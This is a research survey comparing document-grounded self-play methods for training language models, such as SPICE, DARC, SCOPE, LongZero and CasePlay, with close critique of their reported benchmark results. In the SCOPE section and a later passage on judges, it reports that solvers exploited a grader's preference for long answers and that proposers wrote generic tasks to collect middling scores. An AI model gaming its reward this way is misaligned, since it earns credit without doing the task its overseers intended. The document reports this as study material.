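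Further instructions are meant to make guessing harder. The four options must have similar lengths and the same units, and the wrong ones should come from likely mistakes, such as a calculation error or a skipped step. The proposer then has to solve its own question as a student would. It should write better options if a student could eliminate two or more without full understanding, and reject the question if the solution takes fewer than three steps. When a passage is too simple for a hard question, the proposer may return an empty answer.

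Nothing enforces these rules, because the validity check covers only the format. For example, the question from step 50 about the Moon's diameter can be answered with a single stated fact. Its options were 1,391, 3,475, 34,750 and 347,500 km, and anyone with a rough idea of the Moon's size can rule out the last two.

The alien eclipse question, from step 480, is much better but still has a shortcut. Its correct option, 149,600,000 km, is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which many models will recognize without working out the proportion. Liu and colleagues print a late solution that works through the proportion but makes a small error, giving 149,708,489 instead of about 149,707,626. The solver still earns full marks by choosing the closest option.

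How much such shortcuts matter depends on the wrong options. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance of picking the right option after faulty reasoning as

(1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option for other reasons, for instance because the others look absurd. More options reduce the second term and better wrong options reduce the first.

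Their experiments suggest that the quality of the options deserves more attention than the number. They trained models on exam questions cut down to the right option and one wrong one. With the least tempting wrong option, an 8B Llama model scored 49.4 and a 7B Qwen model scored 39.9. The scores rose to 52.4 and 46.7 with a random wrong option, and to 53.2 and 47.0 with the most tempting one. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding the least tempting wrong options. This supports SPICE's instructions on this point, though they help only if the proposer follows them.

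Guo and colleagues also found that models do best when training and test questions have the same number of options, apparently because they adapt to the format. SPICE uses both multiple-choice and free-form questions. Training on multiple choice alone gave better scores on general reasoning than free form alone (35.7 against 31.8), while free form was better for mathematics (52.5 against 46.9). Some of the advantage in general reasoning may come from practice with the format, since several of those tests are multiple choice.

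A different remedy is to change what the proposer earns. *CompassPlay* (2026) starts from the observation that two tasks with the same pass rate can be worth very different amounts as training. It compares two gradients, which are the directions in which training would move the solver's weights. One comes from the proposed task with a verified solution, the other from reference problems that represent the abilities wanted. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

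r = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

This value is 1 when the task and the goal would change the solver in the same direction, and 0 when the task is unrelated to the goal. A task still qualifies only if the solver's pass rate on it is above 0% and below 100%.

This reward beat the usual 1 − p by 1.5 points on coding and 2.65 on mathematics in Absolute Zero's coding tasks, with 32 solved mathematics problems as the reference. The mathematics gain is about as large as the variation between the three runs, so it needs repeating. The proposer can also copy what it is shown, a weakness that could matter for grounded systems. In a second experiment, on theorem proving, the proposer could see the theorem that supplied the reference, and by the 75th iteration 96% of the eligible proposals were near copies of it. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

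SPICE's runs may also be too short to show the full effect of rewarding difficulty alone. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), also about theorem proving, reports that the invented problems get worse when the proposer's reward depends only on the solver's performance, and that this shows only in runs longer than those in earlier work.

### Testing each role against a fixed opponent

A steady pass rate during training is hard to interpret because both roles are changing. Liu and colleagues therefore froze one role as it was at step 200 and paired it with later versions of the other, up to step 640, on a pool of 128 documents.

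The frozen solver's pass rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer trained, while the training solver's pass rate on the frozen proposer's tasks rose from 55% to 85%.

The rise is easier to interpret than the fall, since the later solvers clearly handle the early kind of question better. The pass rate may have fallen because the questions got harder, but ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys would also lower it. The change from the question about the Moon's diameter to the one about the alien eclipse suggests that at least some of the fall comes from harder questions.

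Together, the results show why a proposer has to keep changing. If every question had a pass rate of 85%, the reward would be about 0.47, compared with almost 1 at 55%, so a step-200 proposer that kept writing the same questions would lose about half its reward by step 640. Liu and colleagues also trained a solver with a proposer that never learned, and that solver improved more slowly than the one in the full system.

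### DARC: fixed difficulty levels and a teacher that reads

SPICE's proposer always tailors its tasks to the current solver. *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, January 2026) removes this dependence by finishing the proposer's training before the solver's begins.

In the first stage, the proposer receives a document and a target pass rate, which is 0.8 for an easy question, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.2 for a hard one. It writes eight candidate questions for each combination. A judge, the instruction-trained model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then decides whether each question is based on the document, and a question that fails earns −1. For the rest, a fixed copy of the base model tries to answer without the document, and the proposer earns

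r = 1 − |p − τ|,

where p is the fixed model's pass rate and τ is the target. When the proposer has to write a hard question and the fixed model answers it half the time, the reward is 0.7. The same question would earn the full 1 if the target had been medium.

The judge checks only whether a question is relevant to the document, not whether it has a single right answer. This stops the proposer from ignoring the document and inventing a question of suitable difficulty. SPICE can only discourage this through its prompt. Fan and colleagues say that simple measures of word overlap or similarity of meaning could replace the judge, and that they chose an instruction-trained model mainly because base models often failed to reply in the required format.

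Guessing is a problem in DARC too, because its questions are multiple choice. The published example of a hard question has five options, so a solver that guesses at random is right 20% of the time, which is exactly the target for hard questions. The proposer can therefore earn a high reward for a vague question, as long as the judge accepts it as relevant.

The second stage trains the solver. The finished proposer writes up to 60,000 questions, 20,000 at each difficulty level, and the solver works through them once, from easy to hard. The answer key for each question is the most common of eight answers from a teacher, which is the same model as the solver but can see the document. The solver answers without the document and gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the key. Because the two share weights, the teacher improves whenever the solver does.

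DARC uses information asymmetry twice, between proposer and solver and between teacher and student. The teacher's answer key is still a pseudo-label chosen by vote, as in R-Zero, but the model that votes can look up the answer in the document. In SPICE, the key comes from a single reading by the proposer. When Fan and colleagues withheld the document from the teacher, the 4B model's averages fell by 1.7 points in mathematics and 0.5 in general reasoning, so the second asymmetry helps modestly.

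A filter discards questions on which less than 30% of the teacher's answers agree, so at least three of eight answers must match. This is a very weak requirement for a four-option question, because eight answers fail it only if they split evenly, two per option. A teacher that guessed at random would pass about 96% of the time. The filter can catch more on questions with more options, but the quality of the answer keys depends mainly on how well the teacher reads.

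### Why a moving solver can mislead the proposer

Fan and colleagues justify the separation with a theorem about a simplified game. Every question has a difficulty τ and the solver has an ability φ, both ordinary numbers. (Here τ is a difficulty, so larger means harder, whereas the targets above are pass rates.) The chance of a right answer is

σ(φ − τ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The solver's chance of answering correctly is one half when a question's difficulty equals the solver's ability, φ. The chance is lower for harder questions and higher for easier ones. The proposer's reward falls as this chance moves away from one half, so the ideal difficulty for the proposer is φ.

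Suppose the solver's ability is 0 and the proposer writes questions of difficulty 0.5. The solver gets 38% of them right, which is too few, so the proposer learns to write easier ones, say of difficulty 0.4. Meanwhile, training raises the solver's ability to 1. The solver would now get 62% of the old questions right and 65% of the new ones. The old questions had already become too easy for it, and the new ones are even easier.

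In the theorem's general form, if the solver's ability rises by η in one update, and the difficulty of the proposer's questions exceeds the solver's old ability by less than η, then a small step that improves the proposer's reward against the old solver lowers it against the new one. The same holds in reverse if the solver gets worse. DARC's proposer avoids this problem because its reward depends on a solver that never changes.

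This result covers a single step and doesn't prove that self-play collapses. It applies only when the ideal difficulty moves past the questions during one solver update. The proposer is then already within one update of its target, so its error is limited, and the next round of feedback moves it in the right direction unless the ideal difficulty passes the questions again. The risk grows with how much the solver trains between the proposer's turns. R-Zero trains the solver for several steps in a row, while SPICE updates both roles at every step, so the effect should be smaller in SPICE.

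To look for the effect in practice, Fan and colleagues re-ran R-Zero and tested its successive solvers on questions from its successive proposers, using answer keys from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. If progress were steady, each proposer's questions would be harder than the last. The third proposer's questions were harder, but the fourth's were easier for every solver, and the fifth's were harder again. Liu, Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Absolute Zero's coding tasks. Their estimate of how much reusable structure a model could learn from the invented tasks rose and fell over the iterations instead of growing. They think that rewarding the proposer for tasks with a 50% pass rate only partly keeps it in step with the solver.

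These swings fit the theorem, but they could have other causes. Ambiguous questions also change the measured difficulty, and R-Zero trains its proposer only briefly in each iteration, so the swings could be partly chance. SPICE is a partial counterexample, because its later proposers lowered the frozen solver's pass rate as intended even though its solver changes constantly during training.

In DARC's experiments, replacing the trained proposer with a general-purpose model lowered the 4B solver's scores by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.4 in general reasoning. Training only on easy questions lowered each score by 1.4 points. These results support using a trained proposer and a range of difficulty levels, but they don't isolate the benefit of a fixed target. A direct test would keep the rest of DARC the same and let the target change with the solver.

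One drawback of a fixed target is that DARC's questions don't get harder as the solver improves. The hardest are those that the untrained model answers correctly about one time in five. SPICE's proposer, by contrast, has an incentive to keep raising the difficulty. But DARC's questions can be reused to train other solvers. Every solver that Fan and colleagues tested scored highest on the easy set and lowest on the hard set, and questions from the 4B model's proposer also improved a 1.7B and an 8B solver. Ordering the questions from easy to hard mainly saved time. The solver reached a validation score of 0.7 after 24 steps, compared with 32 when the same questions came in random order.

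## How do documents ground open-ended, long-text and search tasks?

SPICE and DARC use a document to produce a question with a short, checkable answer, then hide the document from the solver. This method doesn't suit every task. An essay has no single right answer, and a model can't be tested on how well it reads a long text if the text is hidden. A model learning to search the web may also need pages that nobody collected beforehand. Several other designs therefore use documents differently.

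### Grading criteria written from a document

One way to grade an open-ended answer is with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a new rubric for each task from a source document. SCOPE starts with three copies of one model. Two copies, the proposer and the solver, train in turns, as in R-Zero, while the third, the judge, never changes.

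The proposer receives a Wikipedia article and one of four task types: long-form question answering, summarization, planning or writing. It searches Wikipedia up to three times, each time for something named in the previous results, and then writes a task that should need a fact from every search. The judge rejects the task if it is unrelated to the article or doesn't make clear which person, place or work it is about. Otherwise, the judge uses the article to write three to five criteria for grading the answer. The solver can search the same collection but isn't given the article or the criteria. The judge then marks each criterion as met or not met, and the answer's score is the share that were met.

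The solver's average score over eight answers replaces the pass rate in R-Zero's reward formula, so the proposer's reward is highest for tasks on which the solver meets half the criteria on average. The solver trains only on tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8.

The tasks change as the proposer learns. Given an article about the cargo ship El Faro, which sank in a hurricane in 2015, the first-iteration proposer asked which hurricane it was and how many of the crew died. Both answers are in the article. By the third iteration, the proposer had looked up the findings of the accident investigation and asked whether the loss was an unavoidable storm casualty or a preventable failure. To answer, the solver has to find the investigation and weigh its findings.

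Kwan and colleagues trained three models for three iterations each. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 9,000 existing prompts. Stronger models had helped write the rubrics for these prompts, and the same frozen judge graded the answers. The table gives averages over eight open-ended benchmarks, which a separate OpenAI model graded, and over seven benchmarks with short factual answers.

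| Model | Open-ended: untrained | Existing prompts | SCOPE | Short answers: untrained | Existing prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

SCOPE does about as well as the existing prompts. It improved creative writing on all three models, while the existing prompts made two of them worse at it. Part of the gain over the untrained models comes from learning to use the search tool in the required format. The gain after the first iteration (3.4 of Qwen3-8B's 5.4 points) is better evidence of improved searching and writing. In a longer run, the same model gained only 0.4 points at the sixth iteration, reaching 44.8.

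The proposer also has to keep learning. When Kwan and colleagues froze it after the first iteration, Qwen3-8B reached only 40.5, and its average rubric score during training rose to 0.71 as the tasks became too easy. DARC also uses a fixed proposer, but that proposer has already learned to write questions at three levels of difficulty.

SCOPE needs two safeguards. The first limits answer length, because language models that grade with rubrics tend to favor longer answers. SCOPE multiplies the rubric score by a factor that is 1 for answers of up to 1,024 tokens and falls smoothly to 0.05 at 2,048, so an answer of 1,536 tokens keeps about half its score. Without this factor, the Qwen3-8B solver wrote longer and longer answers, cut its reasoning short to make room for them, and ended at 32.8, well below the untrained model. The second safeguard is the judge's pair of checks on each task. Without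 them, the proposer increasingly wrote generic tasks that ignored the article but still earned middling scores, and the solver ended at 37.4. Both weakened versions stayed close to the full system for two iterations and fell behind only in the third, so the problem would not have appeared in a shorter experiment.

### Is the rubric or the grading the weak point?

A judge that writes criteria and then applies them can fail at either job. To test the jobs separately, Kwan and colleagues varied the size of the model doing one while an 8-billion-parameter (8B) model did the other. Changing the grader from 4B to 32B made little difference, with benchmark averages between 41.5 and 42.2. The size of the rubric writer mattered more, as a 4B writer lowered the average by 2.8 points, while a 32B writer raised it by only 0.5.

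The rubrics suggest why. One task asked for a summary of the events behind a planned arena and a basketball franchise in Bellevue, Washington. The 4B model's criteria, such as identifying the key events and motivations, mostly restated the task, so almost any answer on the topic could meet them. The 8B model's criteria required answers to include the arena's cost of $150 million and the purchase of the franchise for $125,000 in 2003. Once a criterion names a fact, even a small model can check whether an answer contains it. Rubric quality therefore matters more than grading ability, at least until the rubric writer reliably picks out specific facts. The experiment covers one model family and one iteration of solver training.

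A second rubric system, POP, gives results that seem to disagree. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind R-Zero, describe it in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*. In POP, a model reads up to 1,024 words of the kind of text used for pretraining, then writes a request and a reference answer. It then writes 32 answers without seeing the text. With the text in view again, it writes up to five weighted criteria. Where the text settles a point, it also copies out the correct answer for the grader to use. Finally, it grades each answer on each criterion from 0 to 2.

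POP trains only on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each request, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. It drops pairs that differ in length by more than 100 words, which limits the reward for length alone. POP runs for only one round, and the proposer never learns from the solver's results, so it is self-play in a weaker sense than SCOPE.

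Huang and colleagues tested POP on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, using medical articles, book summaries and general web pages to create three kinds of task. The base model's score on 500 questions from HealthBench, a test of health advice, rose from 26.7 to 29.6, and its creative writing score rose from 42.3 to 44.3. The instruction-tuned model gained 0.8 points on HealthBench and 2.8 on creative writing. On ArenaHard, which covers everyday requests, both versions won about 4% more of their comparisons with GPT-4. Continuing to pretrain the instruction-tuned model on the same text lowered its score on every test, so the benefit comes from the tasks and grades built on the text rather than from further training on the text itself.

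Giving the rubric writer the document helps only a little. When the base model wrote its rubrics without the text, its HealthBench score was about 29, which differed from its score with the text by less than the margin of error. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, rated the answer that POP preferred as at least as good as the rejected one in 85% of pairs when the rubrics were written with the text and 82% when they were written without it.

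Huang and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini take over one job at a time. Agreement rose from 85% to 90% when it wrote the rubrics, and to 93% when it graded with the original rubrics. They conclude that both jobs cause errors, which seems to contradict the finding from SCOPE. But GPT-4o-mini had also produced the ranking that counted as correct, so giving it either job would raise the agreement even if its judgment were no better. The trained model's performance is a fairer test, and POP's HealthBench score stayed about the same when GPT-4o-mini did both jobs.

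POP uses its scores only to separate the best of many answers from the worst, so they don't have to be very accurate. Its full ranking matched GPT-4o-mini's only loosely, with a correlation of 0.34. SCOPE trains on every score, so a vague rubric harms it more. G-Zero, which also trains on open-ended requests, doesn't grade answers, but it has no way to check whether its hints are correct.

### Long texts: real documents or invented ones

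SPICE, SCOPE and POP all hide the source document from the solver. But in long-context reasoning, which means answering questions about tens of thousands of words of text, the solver needs to see the documents. In SPELL (2025), one model plays three roles using raw documents. A questioner writes a question and a reference answer, a responder answers from the documents, and a verifier decides whether the two answers mean the same thing, because a simple text comparison would reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

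This arrangement largely removes the information asymmetry that SPICE depends on. The questioner's main advantage is that picking a few facts and asking about them is easier than finding them in a long text.

If the solver will see the text anyway, the text may not have to be real. Wan and Chen (2026), in *LONGZERO*, have the model invent both the documents and the questions. The obvious method, writing a long document and then asking about it, runs into the weakness that the training is meant to fix, because a model that reads long texts badly can't check questions about them. LongZero therefore works in the opposite order:

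1. The model writes a short, structured description of a fictional world, with 8 to 14 people, places and organizations. It includes four questions that each take three to five linked facts to answer, the answers, and misleading facts that resemble the real evidence.
2. It assigns each fact to one of eight documents, so that the evidence for a question is spread out.
3. It writes each document separately, as an obituary or a magazine feature, for example.
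4. A program shuffles the documents and drops any question whose answer doesn't appear in them.

The model then tries each remaining question up to four times, and the question enters training only if the model gets it right at least once and wrong at least once. Most questions fail this filter, mainly because they are too easy. Wan and Chen's 4B model kept 17.7% of its questions, and their 8B model kept 13.1%.

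One third of the training tasks are simpler. The model has to reproduce one piece, such as the fifth poem about tigers, from a long conversation full of similar pieces. A program assembles these conversations from the model's own writing, so the right answer is known. The list of topics comes from a public OpenAI dataset, a small exception to the "zero data" in the paper's title.

LongZero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on five benchmarks from 54.7 to 57.4, and that of Qwen3-8B from 44.6 to 45.7. Wan and Chen compared this with training on two datasets based on real documents. The first used HotpotQA, an existing collection of questions about Wikipedia, with extra documents added as distractions, and training on it gave averages of 56.6 and 45.0. For the second, a model with 397 billion parameters wrote questions about groups of documents taken from SPELL, and training on these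 questions gave averages of 56.0 and 44.8.

These results don't show that invented documents are better than real ones. Wan and Chen didn't run SPELL, in which the model being trained writes the questions and keeps adapting them. The large model's questions also came with much shorter texts, a median of about 4,700 tokens compared with 19,400 for LongZero's invented worlds on the 4B model. The HotpotQA texts were closer in length, at 14,400 tokens, and their results were closer to LongZero's. LongZero's lead over HotpotQA also depends on its simpler retrieval tasks, which the HotpotQA set lacked. When trained only on LongZero's invented worlds, the 4B model averaged 55.4, lower than with HotpotQA.

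The experiment shows that a model can get better at reading real documents by practicing on fictional ones. On FRAMES, a test based on Wikipedia articles, the 4B model's score rose from 51.3 to 55.8. Fictional documents also have an advantage, because the solver can't answer from memory and has to read them.

When the model invents the documents, nothing outside it keeps the facts consistent. In one invented world, one document named Demetrios Kostas as the founder of a railway company and another named Anastasia Kostas. The model answered once with each name, so the question passed the filter for useful difficulty, and training then penalized an answer that the text supported. A real corpus can also contain contradictions, but the model doesn't create them while writing the task.

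### Live search

A search agent is a model that answers a question by querying a search engine and reading the results, often repeatedly. In Search Self-play, the proposer also searches, and it writes its question from what it finds. The question is used for training only if a model can reach the intended answer when given the pages from the proposer's search, which filters out many faulty questions. The solver then has to answer by searching, without being given those pages.

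This check is a stronger filter than the format check in SPICE because it tests the content of the question, but it can't show that the question has only one correct answer. For example, a question about who runs a company would pass if the proposer's page names a chief executive, even if a newer page names a successor.

The proposer's search path can also help to teach the solver. A single right-or-wrong score after a long search gives little information about which step went wrong. *π-Play* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a teacher, a copy of the model that sees the search path behind each question. The solver still earns a reward for a correct answer, but training also moves its choice of each token towards what the teacher would have chosen at that point. After every update, the teacher's weights move a little towards the solver's, so the two stay close. DARC's teacher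 also has information that its solver lacks, but it supplies only the answer key.

Zhang and colleagues compared π-Play with Dr. Zero, a search self-play system without the teacher, and with Search-R1, which trains on existing questions and answers. The scores below are averages over seven question-answering benchmarks, counting only exact matches as correct.

| Model | Search-R1 | Dr. Zero | π-Play |
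|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.2 | 35.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0 | 38.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.7 | 39.3 | 40.0 |

π-Play improves only slightly on Dr. Zero. The largest gap is on the instruction-tuned model, and two thirds of it comes from a single benchmark. On Qwen3-4B, π-Play did worse than Dr. Zero on all three tests whose questions need one fact, but better on all four whose questions need several, where guidance on individual steps should help most. Zhang and colleagues also report that π-Play learns two to three times as efficiently as ordinary self-play.

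### Knowledge graphs and case reports

A question written from a single passage can't easily connect a result in one paper with a method in another. To make such connections explicit, *SPARK* turns scientific papers into a knowledge graph before training. It first links items within each paper by layout, such as a caption and its figure, and then by explicit references, such as a sentence that cites a figure. A model that reads both text and images then labels pairs of items with similar content by whether one supports, contradicts or derives from the other. Finally, the system links matching concepts across papers.

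The answer key for each question is the last item on the proposer's path through the graph. The solver's reward depends on whether its answer matches the key, whether the path follows real links, and whether the answer's numbers and key terms agree with the graph.

The experiments used a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and a new test of 450 questions about 50 papers. The scores are percentages of correct answers, by the number of links a question requires:

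| Training | One link | Two links | Three links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 54.7 | 51.8 |
| Self-play without graph rewards | 57.3 | 54.7 | 53.3 |
| SPARK | 63.7 | 61.2 | 60.3 |

*SPARK* presents this as evidence that a graph is better than flat text, and that its advantage grows with the number of links. SPARK's lead over the untrained model clearly grows, but its lead over self-play without graph rewards barely changes, from 6.4 points to 7.0. With 150 questions at each level, that difference amounts to one question. The experiment also tests the graph rewards rather than the choice between graphs and text, because the self-play baseline doesn't write questions from passages, as SPICE does. The test questions came from the same kind of graph as the training questions, which favors SPARK, although it also beat the baseline on three public benchmarks.

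The paper attributes part of the gain to the check on the path, but this is hard to reconcile with the printed formula. The formula depends only on the path behind the question, so it gives every answer to that question the same score and can't make one answer more likely than another. The ablation that supports the claim also gives a two-link score of 44.8 for the full system, while the main results give 61.2.

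*CasePlay* (2026) keeps ordinary documents but controls which part of each one the proposer uses. Its corpus is 4,281 medical case reports, which follow a patient from the first symptoms to the outcome. Without guidance, the proposer tends to ask about the most obvious thing, and 64.5% of its questions were about the diagnosis. CasePlay first extracts up to four "knowledge points" from each report, such as how a symptom developed or how the patient responded to treatment. The proposer then asks about each point in turn, with access to the whole report.

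The second change addresses a weakness in using the pass rate as a reward. Among SPICE's medical questions that the solver answered correctly exactly half the time, 31.3% scored 0.6 or less out of 1 for quality. In CasePlay, the solver therefore also acts as a judge. It sees the question, the answer key and the proposer's reasoning, and rates how many clues the question combines, how much reasoning it needs and how plausible the wrong options are. Unlike SCOPE's rubrics, these ratings apply to the question and not to the solver's answer. The system compares each of the four scores with those of other questions about the same report, and the proposer's advantage is

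A = difficulty + 0.2 × (clues + reasoning + options).

All the self-play methods started from the same model, Qwen3-8B-Base after a short round of supervised training on the case reports. CasePlay raised the model's average on seven medical and scientific benchmarks from 63.1 to 66.2, compared with 65.0 for DARC, 63.7 for SPICE and 62.4 for R-Zero, which uses no documents. On a 4B model, CasePlay's lead over DARC was smaller, at 58.8 to 58.1. Removing the knowledge points lowered the 8B model's score by 1.3 points, and removing the quality ratings lowered it by 1.9. The supervised training had already raised the base model's average from 41.0 to 63.1, a much larger gain than self-play added.

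### Where a model's own judgment comes back in

These designs all make checking a task easier than solving it. Usually a document makes this possible by giving the proposer or the judge information that the solver has to find or work out. LongZero gets a similar advantage from a one-page description of an invented world, which fixes the answer before the long text exists. That can be enough to teach a model to read, but the model can't learn facts about real subjects such as railways or medicine from it.

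None of the designs removes the model's judgment completely. They move it to different places:

| Design | What the solver works from | What a model still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | The task and its own searches | Whether the task is sound, what a good answer contains, and whether an answer contains it |
| POP | The request alone | What a good answer contains, and how well each answer does |
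| SPELL | The documents | Whether two answers mean the same |
| LongZero | Documents the model invented | Whether the invented facts agree with one another |
| Search Self-play | Pages it finds itself | What the proposer's pages say in answer to the question |
| SPARK | The question | How facts in the papers relate |
| CasePlay | The question alone | Whether the question is worth asking |

Some of these judgments are much safer than others. Deciding whether "3,475 km" and "about 3,500 kilometers" are the same answer is a narrow question, and an error affects one grade. A wrong link in a knowledge graph can affect every question whose path includes it. A general bias in the judge, such as a preference for long answers, is worse still, because the model will learn to exploit it during training, as happened in the version of SCOPE without a length limit.

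It also matters whether the judge changes during training. SCOPE's judge is frozen, so its standards can't drift along with the solver, but they can't rise either. CasePlay's judge is the current solver. The average quality rating of its questions rose steadily during training, which could mean that the questions got better or that the judge got more lenient. *CasePlay* reports a correlation of 0.71 between these ratings and those of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. But a correlation measures only whether two judges rank questions similarly, and it stays the same if one of them adds a point to every score. Such leniency wouldn't affect the proposer's reward, which depends on comparisons between questions about the same report, but it could explain the rising ratings, so they are weak evidence that the questions improved. The benchmark score was 66.2 with the ratings and 64.3 without them,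 which is better evidence that the ratings help.

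## How much better does grounded self-play perform?

Yang and colleagues describe the usual argument for documents, which is that a proposer without them tends to recycle concepts the solver already knows. If that holds the solver back, training on document-based tasks should raise its scores on independent tests. Three research groups have compared SPICE with R-Zero on mathematics and general reasoning, and SPICE had the higher overall average in all eleven comparisons. Its lead ranged from 0.2 to 5.4 points, and SPICE's own developers reported the two largest leads.

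### SPICE's own comparison

Liu and colleagues tested each model on seven mathematics benchmarks and four general reasoning benchmarks, which include graduate-level science questions. Besides R-Zero and Absolute Zero, they tried a system in which a larger 32-billion-parameter model writes questions from documents but never learns from the results. The table gives averages over all eleven benchmarks. The OctoThinker models derive from Llama.

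| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B proposer with documents | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE beat the better of the two systems without documents by 2.2 to 4.2 points. The fixed proposer did much worse, even though it had documents and was far larger than the models it taught. It beat R-Zero only on the two smaller models and lost to it on both 8B models. So documents don't guarantee better results than ungrounded self-play, even when a strong model writes the questions.

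These results compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of using documents. SPICE also differs from R-Zero in its question formats, its version of GRPO, its length of training and the number of answers it samples per question (eight, against five in this re-run of R-Zero).

The overall averages also give a test with 30 questions as much weight as one with thousands. On Qwen3-4B, SPICE's biggest leads over R-Zero were 13.9 points on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, 12.5 on the AMC competition problems, which number 40, and 11.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Those three tests account for nearly two thirds of its overall lead. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the chance error in its score is roughly

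√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is about 8 points for 40 questions and a score near one half. The AMC lead amounts to five questions and could be mostly luck. Two of the general tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, have more than ten thousand questions each, and there SPICE led by 4.4 and 2.4 points. Luck with the questions can't explain leads of that size, though a second training run might still give different ones.

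Some of the scores may be copying errors. On OctoThinker-8B, seven of SPICE's eleven scores equal, to the decimal, the best score from any other method on the same test. A tie is unremarkable on a test with 40 questions, but it should be rare on MMLU-Pro, where SPICE and R-Zero both score 37.4.

### The same comparison in other hands

R-Zero looks stronger in its own paper than in the re-run by Liu and colleagues. On Qwen3-4B, Huang and colleagues report 79.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the re-run gave 72.6. R-Zero's published average over the same seven mathematics tests is 49.9 for the 4B model and 53.7 for the 8B, close to SPICE's 50.6 and 54.3. On the three general tests that both papers use, SPICE leads R-Zero's published scores by 2.4 points on the 4B model and 4.0 on the 8B. By these figures, grounding helps mainly outside mathematics, which would make sense, since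 half of SPICE's documents are general web text and R-Zero trains only on mathematics.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. In R-Zero's paper, the untrained OctoThinker-8B averages 36.4 in mathematics. In SPICE's paper, the untrained model averages 26.1 and the fully trained one 36.9. The 10.3-point gap between the untrained scores, which comes from different test setups and perhaps different versions of the model, is nearly as large as the 10.8 points SPICE gained from training.

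R-Zero scores lower in SPICE's paper than in its own, but probably not because SPICE's re-run was poor. On the five mathematics tests that all the papers share, the R-Zero version of Qwen3-4B averages 65.3 in R-Zero's paper and 60.0 in the SPICE re-run by Liu and colleagues. Two other papers have scores close to SPICE's. Li and colleagues report 61.0, and Yu and colleagues, whose team includes R-Zero's two main authors, got 61.1 when they re-ran it for a later paper.

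The safest comparisons are therefore those within one paper. The table shows SPICE's lead over R-Zero in overall average according to each group.

| Model | Liu and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 4.9 | – | 2.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Outside its own paper, SPICE typically leads R-Zero by one to two points. The other two groups were presenting their own systems, DARC and WIST, so neither had a reason to favor SPICE over R-Zero.

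Their comparisons have weaknesses too. Fan and colleagues ran SPICE themselves but took the R-Zero scores for the Qwen models from Yu and colleagues. Fan and colleagues' R-Zero scores for OctoThinker-8B are identical to those in SPICE's paper, so they aren't independent evidence about R-Zero. Li and colleagues gave SPICE only mathematical documents. In SPICE's own tests on the 4B model, leaving out the general documents lowered the score by 1.7 points, which would explain less than half of the drop in SPICE's lead from 5.4 to 1.2 points.

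The results from these two groups also don't confirm that the advantage is mainly in general reasoning. On Qwen3-4B, Fan and colleagues reported that SPICE led by 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.3 in general reasoning, while Li and colleagues reported leads of 1.1 and 1.2 points, respectively. On Qwen3-8B, SPICE was 0.3 points behind R-Zero on the general tests, although its purely mathematical corpus put it at a disadvantage there.

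Newer grounded systems have larger reported leads. DARC beat R-Zero by 4.0 points on Qwen3-4B, 2.6 on Qwen3-8B and 5.4 on OctoThinker-8B. WIST, which retrieves its documents from the open web, beat R-Zero by 1.2 to 2.5 points across four models. These figures come from the systems' own developers, as SPICE's largest leads do, and developers usually tune their own system more than its rivals.

### Taking the documents away

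Comparing different systems can't show how much the documents contribute. That requires testing the same system with and without them. Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B and report an average score of 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without. The 3.2-point difference is respectable, but the main results give 44.9 for what should be the same system with documents, a point higher than in this test.

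A bigger problem is that the figure of 40.7 appears in two other places in the paper, as the average for the complete Absolute Zero system and as the average for SPICE with Absolute Zero's reward formula in place of its own. These two results also match on all eleven benchmarks. Two separate training runs would almost never agree so exactly, so the scores reported for the reward formula are probably those of Absolute Zero itself. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about the reward, because Absolute Zero also differs from SPICE in its tasks, answer keys and training algorithm.

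The score without documents could match by coincidence. If it also comes from Absolute Zero, the experiment compared practice on documents with practice on Python programs, and nobody tested SPICE without its documents. Actually removing them would still change two things at once, because they supply both the content of the questions and the answer keys. DARC's experiment with a teacher that can't see the document changes only the answer keys, and the loss was modest.

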